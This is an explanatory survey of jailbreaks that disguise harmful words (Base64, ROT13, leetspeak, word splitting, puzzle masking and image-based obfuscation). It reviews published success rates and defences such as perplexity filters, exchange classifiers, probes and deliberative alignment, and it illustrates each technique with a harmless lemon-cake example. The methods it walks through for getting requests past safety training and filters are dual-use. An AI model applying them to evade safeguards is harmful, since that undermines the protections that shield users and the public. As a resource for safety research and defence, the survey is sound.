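# Jailbreaks that hide harmful words: ciphers, ASCII art, split words and cross-modal obfuscation

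## How models and filters block harmful requests

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and many also run separate software that screens users' inputs and the model's outputs. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as part of a story or ask the model to play a character without rules. Others disguise the words that would reveal the request as harmful. An encoding attack rewrites all or part of a request in a form that the model must decode. A splitting attack breaks up or masks the sensitive words and has the model reconstruct them. Since models began to accept images, attackers have also used cross-modal obfuscation,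 which hides a request so that its meaning is clear only when the model interprets image and text together.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse every question about lemons, and a user wants to ask "How do I bake a lemon cake?" The user only has to disguise the word "lemon", which could be written as "l-e-m-o-n" or "bGVtb24=" (the same five letters in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in plain characters), drawn with keyboard symbols, or replaced with a photograph of the fruit. Whether any of these works depends on how the system processes the message before the user gets an answer.

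### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, so language models do not work on letters directly. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* puts the vocabulary of GPT-4 at 100,277 tokens and that of GPT-5 at 200,019. The model computes with embeddings, which are long lists of values that each represent the meaning of one token (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). Each token's number points to its embedding.

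Chunks of text that appear often get their own number. Most models use byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts from single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how current versions start from bytes and apply the learned merges to new text in a fixed order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Common words end up as one symbol, while rare ones stay in pieces. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four.

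For "lemon", the merges might run from "o" and "n" to "on", from "l" and "e" to "le", then to "lem", and finally to the whole word. In "l-e-m-o-n", hyphens separate the letters, so none of those merges can apply and the tokenizer uses short tokens of letters and hyphens. The string "bGVtb24=" contains none of the letter pairs in "lemon", so the tokenizer cuts it into other fragments from its vocabulary. The exact cuts vary from model to model. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens under one tokenizer and nine under another, and that an essay needs more tokens as random characters replace more of the original ones. Even a capital letter or a leading space can change the token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* shows the word "red" receiving a different token number in each of three positions.

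A person reads the three spellings of "lemon" as the same word, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers for each and can link them only through what it learned in training.

### Safety training and refusal

A model learns most of its abilities in pretraining, on enormous quantities of text. Safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, comes later and uses far less material. Developers typically begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards its better answers to further requests. As a result, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble those in its training, but its abilities extend to kinds of input that safety training does not cover. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this weakness mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*.

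Whether a model refuses can depend on wording, even in plain English. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 refused a question about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the phrasing hinted at harm, but answered in full when the same question was phrased in drier, more technical terms.

OpenAI switched to safe-completion training for GPT-5 partly for this reason. In the reinforcement stage, each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A detailed harmful answer has a safety score of zero, so its reward is zero however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is low. The model gets the highest reward by answering the permissible part of a question, or by declining with an explanation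 and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move away from bare refusals. Because the score depends more on what the answer contains than on how the question looks, hiding harmful words should be less effective. Jailbreaks also become harder to count, since a model can now reply politely and at length while leaving out everything harmful.

### Checks on the text

Operators of commercial services add further checks outside the model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that someone who runs an open model on their own computer usually has none of these checks unless they install some themselves.

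An input filter checks the user's text or image before the model answers. The simplest is a keyword list, which compares the message's characters with a set of banned words. A list containing "lemon" blocks the plain question, but it also blocks a question about lemon-scented soap and misses "l-e-m-o-n" unless the operator strips out hyphens first. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes that keyword filters also have trouble with adversarial suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that an attacker's software appends to a request to get the model to answer.

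Those suffixes are the reason for the perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The filter runs the message through a language model, often a different one from the model it protects, and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

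where the last term is the probability of token number *t* after all the earlier ones. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reads the result as a measure of fluency: the lower the number, the more predictable the text. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Take a question of ten tokens in which six have that probability, while the four tokens of a coded word have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity comes to about 240. Put the same four tokens into a message of 100 tokens, the rest of them ordinary, and it falls back to about 26, because the formula averages over the whole text.

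Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a version that avoids this dilution. It cuts the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags the message if any chunk has too high a perplexity. The filter measures how unusual the text is, regardless of what it asks for. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English, so all of those requests pass.

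Developers train moderation classifiers on labelled examples to estimate how likely a message is to be harmful. These classifiers use the meaning of the whole message, so a good one would also catch "that sour yellow citrus fruit". But each classifier has its own tokenizer and training history, so it will recognise "bGVtb24=", which is "lemon" in Base64, only if it has learned to or if another program decodes the string first. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) includes a decoding step. It measures the length of the input and the share of its characters that belong to the Base64 alphabet, and if both are high enough, it tries to decode the text before passing it on. The step handles only Base64, and it decodes either the entire input or nothing, so it can't decode a single encoded word in an English sentence.

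### Checks on the answer

An output classifier is a separate model that checks the answer for harmful content. This helps against disguised questions, because a recipe that calls for lemon zest is plain to read however the user spelled "lemon". In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built an input classifier that reads only the user's input and an output classifier that reads only the model's output. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, so it can intervene partway through.

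The user can respond by asking for a disguised answer as well. A capable classifier may still decode an answer written in Base64, but a substitution defined in the question is harder to detect. If the user asks the model to write "sunshine" wherever it means lemon, a recipe might call for the juice of two sunshines, and a classifier that reads only the output has little evidence of what the word means. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers used tricks of this sort to get past Anthropic's earlier system. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question that produced it.

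They also added linear probes. A probe uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, rather than the text of the question or answer. It turns a weighted sum of these activations into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Every classifier needs a cut-off, and a stricter one blocks more innocent conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with the older pair, they set the cut-off to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

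### Images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. A common design has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows in the context of the others. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The projector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's own embeddings. The language model receives a single sequence, with the image vectors before or among the embeddings of the text tokens, and its attention layers combine information across positions in both the image and the text. Some VLMs instead feed the image in through additional layers, which also let the language model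 use image and text together.

This process does not need to turn the picture into words. If a user sends a photograph of a lemon, or an image of the printed word "lemon", and asks "How do I bake a cake with this?", no token for "lemon" enters the model. The language model can still name the fruit or read the word from the vectors, because vision encoders commonly learn from pictures paired with captions.

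A filter that reads only the user's typed text therefore finds nothing to block. Operators can use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from an image, then check that text with a keyword list or a classifier. OCR detects the printed word "lemon" but returns nothing for a photograph of one. A broader approach is to have a model describe the image and then check the description. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) discusses one such defence and notes that it fails against images that attackers have altered with fine visual noise, because a description cannot capture the noise.

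### Access and success

A black-box attack needs only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. In Wei and colleagues' description of such an attack on a chatbot, the attacker cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data, and cannot change the operator's standing instructions or earlier messages, but can read a response and try again with a different input. Pratap and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which defence is in place. Anyone can put a word into Base64 with a free converter, whereas the adversarial suffix attack that Jain and colleagues used as their test case relies on access to the weights of open models and a budget of 513,000 model evaluations.

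Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which they judge that the attack succeeded. Judging success is the difficult part, and the rule differs between papers. Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They counted only the on-topic answers as successes, without grading their quality or accuracy. If a model decoded the hidden word wrongly and answered a different request, its response would count as unclear.

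### The condition every attack must meet

A hidden word works only if the model's safety training and any filter around it fail to recognise the request, but the model can still recover it. Wei and colleagues give an example of each condition. A filter built on a model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64 instructions, so the attack mostly produced confusion, but it became useful against GPT-4, which could follow them.

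Researchers have used harmless tasks to measure how well models recover broken-up text. Zheng and colleagues left the text unchanged but overrode the tokenizer, feeding models single characters instead of the usual whole words. Across 20 benchmarks, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its usual performance on average, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 62.0%. Stronger models generally kept more of their performance. This is only indirect evidence about how models read "l-e-m-o-n", because the hyphens change the text itself. Models are also worse at reading split text in languages other than English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) describes a similar test in 27 languages, in which splitting text into characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by about 41% and Qwen3-8B's by about 16%.

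A model that can decode a disguised request may still answer it less well, because decoding takes effort. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

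## Base64 and the gap between ability and safety training

Programmers use Base64 to send images and attachments through systems that accept only plain text, not to keep anything secret. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used it to get harmful requests past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then OpenAI's and Anthropic's most thoroughly safety-trained models.

### How "lemon" becomes "bGVtb24="

A computer stores each of the five letters as a byte, a group of eight bits. Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and each number stands for a character in a fixed alphabet: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and two symbols for 62 and 63.

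The bytes for "lem" are 01101100, 01100101 and 01101101. The encoder regroups these bits in sixes as 011011, 000110, 010101 and 101101, which are the numbers 27, 6, 21 and 45. In Base64, those numbers stand for "bGVt". The remaining letters, "on", have the bytes 01101111 and 01101110. Their 16 bits fill two groups of six with four bits left over, so the encoder adds two zeros to complete a third group. The three groups are the numbers 27, 54 and 56, or "b24", and an equals sign fills the empty fourth place.

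Three bytes therefore become four characters. Wei and colleagues mistakenly write that Base64 turns each byte into three characters, which would make the encoding of "lemon" fifteen characters long instead of eight. The error doesn't affect their experiments.

Because one Base64 character can contain bits from two neighbouring letters, the code for a word depends on its position in the text. If the user encodes the whole question "How do I bake a lemon cake?", the space before "lemon" is grouped with "l" and "e", and the word comes out as "IGxlbW9u". A keyword filter that lists only "bGVtb24=", the code for "lemon" alone, would miss it.

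*LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn Base64 during pretraining, without being deliberately taught it, because many web pages contain it and understanding it helps a model predict those pages.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues attribute the Base64 attack's success to mismatched generalization, in which a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 had been trained on enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, so it had never learned to refuse them. The researchers inferred this cause from the models' behaviour because they could not inspect either company's training data.

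They named a second weakness, competing objectives, which requires no disguise. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean doing badly at the first two. In prefix injection, the user asks about lemon cake in plain English but tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and is then unlikely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary writing. In refusal suppression, the user forbids the words that refusals usually contain.

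To check that the wording mattered, the researchers tested altered versions of both attacks. With prefix injection, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of requests, but only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". With refusal suppression, the rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed the attack's rules.

The two weaknesses need different fixes. Developers could in principle narrow a mismatch by extending safety training to more kinds of input. Competing objectives are harder to remove because the training itself rewards conflicting behaviour. OpenAI's published method for an earlier model, for example, rewarded the model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour even during safety training. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining.

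### The 2023 experiments

The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in late April and early May 2023. They curated a set of 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The companies had used examples like these to improve their models, so the set was a demanding test for an attacker.

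The researchers used a second set of 317 requests, written by GPT-4, to check whether the best attacks also worked beyond the first 32. This set contained only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer in plain form, and the researchers did not look at it until they had collected the data. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through every attack to see whether the model could still handle an ordinary request in that form.

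The table gives results for the curated set. The first figure in each cell is the share of on-topic answers, and the second is the share of unclear ones. The rest were refusals.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 3% |
| ROT13 | 16% / 62% | 3% / 91% | 6% / 75% |
| Base64 question only | 9% / 3% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 47% |
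| Base64 answer only | 6% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 91% |
| Base64 question and answer | 34% / 0% | 38% / 6% | 3% / 91% |
| Base64 with several other tricks | 94% / 3% | 81% / 12% | 3% / 97% |

Encoding both the question and the answer worked far better than encoding either alone, with 11 successes in 32 requests on GPT-4 and 12 on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues also conclude that encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On GPT-4, encoding only the question succeeded three times and encoding only the answer succeeded twice. On Claude v1.3 the order was reversed, with none against one. With 32 requests, each success changes the rate by only about three percentage points.

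GPT-4 refused 88% of the requests when only the question was in Base64, so its safety training often worked on Base64 input. In one published transcript, GPT-4 decoded a question about money laundering into English, then declined to help. This suggests that it refused because its reply now contained the request in English, the form that safety training covers. When the prompt also demands Base64 output, the model no longer writes the request out in English. Wei and colleagues similarly infer that the first part of a reply steers the model towards or away from refusal, which prefix injection also exploits. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) divides mismatched generalization into input and output kinds, and the full Base64 attack uses both.

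Adding prefix injection and refusal suppression to Base64 raised the success rates to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude v1.3. The strongest version also added rules about style and format and asked for the answer as content for a particular website. It succeeded on 94% of the curated requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3. On the 317 held-out requests the rates were 93% and 87%, so the researchers had not simply fitted the attack to the curated set. These rates are for the combined techniques, and Base64 alone succeeded on only about a third of the curated requests.

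On each model, at least one of the attacks worked for every curated request. One of them, a splitting attack, worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude v1.3. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against others. AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, but Claude v1.3 was still slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4 to Base64.

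### When the model cannot read the message

GPT-3.5 Turbo was poorly defended, since AIM worked on it 97% of the time, but it could not read Base64. It failed even the harmless unicorn question under every version of the Base64 attack.

GPT-4 had the same trouble, though milder, with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "lemon" becomes "yrzba". It got the unicorn question right, but 62% of its responses to harmful requests were unclear. In one published example, it answered a ROT13 question about where to buy unlicensed guns with a list of websites for unlicensed fonts.

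Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols ("l3m0n"), failed for the opposite reason. It stays close to ordinary spelling, and GPT-4 refused 84% of the requests while Claude v1.3 refused all of them. Base64 worked better for attackers because both models could often understand requests written in it but did not reliably refuse them. But Claude v1.3 failed the unicorn question under the full Base64 attack, so some of its on-topic answers may have been poor.

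Small open models still behave much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests each. The models gave harmful help in 22.9% of cases in plain English and 0.13% (two of 1,500 responses) in Base64. In Base64, 65.6% of responses showed that the model had misunderstood. With leetspeak and added emojis, 2.4% of responses gave harmful help and 36.5% showed a misunderstanding. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain requests but none in Base64. It often claimed to have decoded the message but answered something else, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce. The misunderstanding rates may be somewhat too high, because a human checker sometimes classed responses as refusals that the automated judge had classed as misunderstandings. Also,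 all the models whose format was recorded ran in a compressed form, which can weaken them.

A test that counts only harmful answers would record Mistral's confusion as a gain in safety. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, recommend sending harmless requests through the same encoding, and credit Wei and colleagues' unicorn question as an earlier version of this check. None of their four models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could read Base64, so their main comparison used text in look-alike letters from other alphabets, which all four could read. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests in this form, but it also refused 99% of the harmless ones.

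Somewhat larger models can be more vulnerable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a Base64 test with 150 harmful requests on two versions of Qwen2.5. About 21% of responses from the 14-billion-parameter model and 18% from the 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is low, and the average scores were small, but the attack sometimes worked. No model in the study could decode ROT13. Even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer may be of little use. In an example from *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused a plain question about cutting down a stop sign, then answered the Base64 version with "definitely" and a string of near-nonsense.

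### Must safeguards be as capable as the model?

The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 led Wei and colleagues to call for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter may be unable to read what the model can. They expected the problem to grow with scale, and guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13. Developers also could not list all the dangerous formats in advance, because models could come up with their own. When asked to disguise requests in a way they could decode, Claude v1.3 came up with Base64 and GPT-4 with leetspeak in Spanish.

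They were right that models would learn to read more encodings. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (April 2026), Sweigart sent several chatbots a harmless ROT13 message asking them to call the sender Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all did so. Base64 has also become easier for models. *Base64Bench* (October 2025) asked models to encode and decode 1,700 pieces of text without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, and GPT-5, with reasoning set to minimal, got 65.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also perfectly decoded 58% of a set of random strings about 130 characters long. It could not have memorised those, so it must have learned at least part of the procedure.

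*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Anthropic's models could work through such disguises by applying 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Base64 and leetspeak barely lowered the more capable models' scores. An attacker who gets a Base64 request past such a model's safeguards can now expect a competent answer, which was much less certain in 2023.

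Greater ability can also help a model refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. Its main example is a harmful ROT13 request with almost the same accompanying instructions that Wei and colleagues had used. The model o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies it as an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses. GPT-4 could do something similar only by writing the decoded question in its reply, which a demand for Base64 output prevented. A reasoning model can decode the request before it starts its reply, and because the model does the safety check itself, the check has the same decoding ability as the model. OpenAI selected this one example, so it shows that the defence can work but not how often it does. Zhu and colleagues' scores don't measure that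 either, since models have no reason to refuse harmless biology questions.

The case for parity is weaker for a separate filter, which can block a coded message without understanding it. Claude Opus 4.6 never answered Sweigart's ROT13 greeting because a safety filter paused the chat. Anthropic warns, on a help page Sweigart quotes, that Base64 strings and other encoded data can trigger its filters. But a filter that blocks messages without decoding them also stops harmless ones, and programmers have many ordinary reasons to paste Base64 into a chat. To let harmless messages through, an operator needs a filter that can decode them.

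Blocking encoded text also depends on recognising that it is encoded. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks against Anthropic's exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it, but the classifier failed to block between 52% and 92% of the requests written in some elaborate ciphers, depending on the cipher and the model. One of these ciphers hides each character's number inside a modified Fibonacci sequence. The ciphers also reduced the models' performance on the harmless questions by roughly a third. The models could still answer many questions in a code that the classifier often failed to stop, which is the kind of gap Wei and colleagues had warned about.

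## Splitting and masking words

A user can hide a word without encoding it. For example, the user can store "lem" under one name and "on" under another, then ask how to bake a cake with the two joined together. The word "lemon" never appears in the message. Researchers call this payload splitting or token smuggling, and they use the same names for cutting a sentence between its words. Some newer attacks replace the word with a puzzle or a definition. These methods leave different traces in the message, so a filter that stops one may miss another.

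### An idea from malware

Malware authors sometimes break a harmful program, the payload, into parts that an antivirus scanner lets through, and have the victim's computer put them back together. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this technique to language models. They argue that a model trained to follow instructions can work like a computer running a program. It can store text under a name, join pieces of text, carry out steps in order and choose between steps based on a condition. An attacker can therefore send harmless-looking pieces along with instructions for combining them.

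The researchers tested this on OpenAI's models with 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attack counted as successful if it triggered neither the input nor the output filter and the model gave a useful answer. Thirteen scenarios, including all the scams and product promotions, worked with no disguise. Splitting worked on 11 of the other 12, the 92% the researchers report. Two other methods, misspelling sensitive terms and building up a fictional scene over several messages, worked on all 12. OpenAI blocked many of the specific prompts after the researchers reported them in January 2023, but modified versions still worked.

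Most of Kang and colleagues' examples split a sentence but leave each word whole. In one case, the filters caught a version with a misspelling and another with a split sentence. The researchers got past the filters by combining the two methods and also cutting a sensitive abbreviation in half.

### Splitting inside a word

Wei and colleagues use the term "payload splitting" only for cutting up sensitive words, and they automated the process. They asked GPT-4 which words in a request a content filter should flag. They then cut those words into numbered pieces, listed the pieces out of order, and replaced each word in the request with a formula for joining its pieces. Before the request, the prompt gave a harmless solved example, a question about Jupiter's moons with "Galilean" split into three pieces. The prompt also told the model not to write out the reassembled request, since doing so might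 have led it to refuse.

On the curated requests, the attack matched Base64's 34% success rate on GPT-4 and beat it on Claude v1.3, with 59%. Only attacks that combined Base64 with other tricks did better on Claude. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack worked on three requests (9%), compared with one for plain English. Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack does not work on this model because the model cannot understand such complex inputs. Two extra successes are little evidence of an effect, but this explanation fits splitting less well than it fits Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the harmless unicorn question in split form and refused 53% of the harmful requests, so it may often have understood them.

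More capable models also made mistakes. About 28% of GPT-4's responses and 16% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. In one published example, Claude v1.3 put the words in the wrong order when rebuilding a two-word phrase.

Contestants used similar tricks in HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. The organisers gave each model a task, such as translation, and contestants tried to make it print a harmless phrase or reveal a key instead. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) treats payload splitting and token smuggling as one technique, in which the user divides the input and has the model combine the parts. It lists fill-in-the-blank attacks separately, in which the user supplies part of a word, such as "lemo", and the model predicts the rest. The paper reports no success rate for splitting alone,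 so the competition is better evidence of what people tried than of how well splitting worked.

One challenge rejected any input containing certain words, including the last word of the target phrase. The second-placed team replaced a letter of that word with a symbol and told the model which letter it stood for, as a user might write "@emon" and explain that "@" means "l". In another challenge, the organisers used splitting as a defence by automatically putting a backslash before every character the contestant typed. The models struggled to follow instructions in that form. Contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, because a single Chinese character can carry as much meaning as several Latin letters.

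### Splitting a sentence

Splitting a request between words helps only if no single phrase reveals the request. If a model refuses every question about lemons, splitting the request into "bake" and "a lemon cake" achieves nothing. The split can help if the model will discuss both baking and lemons and refuses only to explain how to bake with lemons, because it would not refuse either phrase by itself.

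Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DrAttack*, automated this kind of splitting in three steps:

1. GPT-4 analyses the grammar of the request, and software groups the words into phrases.
2. GPT-4 swaps some of the phrases to make a harmless request with the same structure, such as one for a carrot cake. The prompt shows the target model how the harmless phrases fit together and what a helpful answer looks like, then supplies the phrases of the real request. The model follows the pattern without a direct instruction to rebuild the request.
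3. Software tries synonyms for the phrases, looking for a version that the model will answer.

The researchers measured how likely two families of open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, were to begin a response with the words of a refusal. The probability was lower when the request arrived in fragments. They attribute this to reduced attention to harmful combinations of words, although the test did not measure attention.

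They then ran the full attack on nine models, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench. On GPT-4 it succeeded 63% of the time according to a GPT judge and 80% according to human raters. The researchers attribute such gaps to disclaimers at the end of harmful answers, which affected the GPT judge. The human rating was also lenient, because a response counted as harmful if even one volunteer marked it so. The volunteers were asked whether the text was harmful, not whether it answered the request.

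The success rate on the newer GPT-4o was 77%. For Claude 2, it was 26% or 27% in the main results, depending on the judge, but 64% or 66% in an appendix comparison that appears to use the same test. On MasterKey, a set of 50 requests with different sentence structures, human raters found a success rate of 24.4% on GPT-4. The researchers may have used a later version of GPT-4 there, but the drop suggests that the 80% rate does not reliably predict results on requests outside AdvBench.

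Li and colleagues also report that the attack struggles when a request contains an extremely explicit word, or a phrase with no milder synonym.

### Replacing a word with a clue

Ahn and Lee (2026), in *PUZZLED*, remove the telling words altogether and have the model work them out. Their software masks three to six words per request, more in longer ones. It starts with words on a list of harmful terms, then takes words that reveal the topic, and finally the longest remaining nouns and verbs. In the cake question it might mask "bake", "lemon" and "cake", leaving "How do I … a … …?" The software then hides the missing words in one of three puzzles:

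- **Word search:** the words run across, down or diagonally through a grid of random letters. The prompt also gives a clue for each word, with its length, its part of speech and an indirect definition. For "lemon", this might be "five-letter noun for a sour yellow fruit".
- **Anagram:** the software joins all the masked words and shuffles the letters into one long string. There are no definitions.
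- **Crossword:** symbols replace letters that the words share. If "#" stands for "e", "@" for "a" and "%" for "k", the words become "b@%#", "l#mon" and "c@%#". A clue to one word reveals letters in the others.

Ahn and Lee tested the puzzles on all 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 for harm, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. With the best puzzle for each model, the success rates were 96.5% on GPT-4.1, 94.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 92.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86.7% on GPT-4o and 74.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. The average of these is 88.8%, although the paper also reports it as 88.5% and 85.1%. An attacker would not know the best puzzle for a model without testing, but each type of puzzle averaged more than 75% on its own.

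The researchers also reran several older attacks on the same models. The most successful, ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, averaged 61.7%. PUZZLED's lead may come partly from having three puzzle types to choose from, but even its weakest type did better than ReNeLLM.

Ahn and Lee argue that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to their attack, because the attack succeeded most often on the largest model and least often on the smallest. This is weak evidence, since the sizes are anecdotal estimates and the five models also differ in their safety training. A test on 100 requests is more informative, because it tried each model at several levels of difficulty. As the number of masked words rose from one to six, the attack generally became more successful on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much less successful on Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the smaller model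 could no longer solve the puzzles.

### What a filter can recover

The literature often conflates these methods. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) defines payload splitting as breaking harmful content into harmless parts that the model recombines, and includes attacks spread over several messages. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) applies the term to prompts that present a harmful task as a series of steps. For filtering, the most important difference between these methods is what remains in the message.

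| Method | Lemon example | What remains in the message | How to recover the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting inside a word | "lem" and "on" | All the letters, but not the word | Join the pieces |
| Splitting a sentence | "bake" and "a lemon cake" | Every word, but not the full request | Join the phrases |
| Replacing a word with a clue | "a sour yellow fruit" | The meaning, but not the word | Work out the answer |

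PUZZLED does not fit neatly into one row because its word search supplies both letters and definitions, while its anagram supplies only scrambled letters.

Suppose a filter gives each piece *p* a harm score *s*(*p*) and blocks the message if any score is above a threshold *τ*. A request in *k* pieces gets through when

$$\max_i s(p_i)\le \tau < s(p_1p_2\cdots p_k)$$

where the last term is the score of the joined text. "Lem" could be the start of "lemming", and "on" is one of the commonest words in English, so both get low scores. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a filter strict enough to block "on" would block nearly everything.

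A filter that joins the pieces first avoids this problem. Joining "lem" and "on" restores the plain word, so the filter gives the split request the same score as the original and catches it if it would have caught the original.

If the pieces are named, a short program can join them. *SafeScientist* (2025) describes code that assembles a message from named pieces as a "tell-tale sign" of this attack. Programmers also routinely join text this way, so, as with Base64, an operator would do better to join the pieces and check the result than to block every such message. If the user explains in ordinary prose how to join the pieces, the filter may need a language model to follow the instructions.

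Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic about input filters. They cite the halting problem, a proof that no general method can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. They argue by analogy that a filter cannot always predict what a prompt will make a model do unless it runs the model first. But a filter can easily join two strings itself, and an operator can also run a model as part of the filter. The argument is stronger for puzzles, where a filter may need to reason roughly as well as the model it protects. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would probably make a poor filter for PUZZLED prompts with many masked words.

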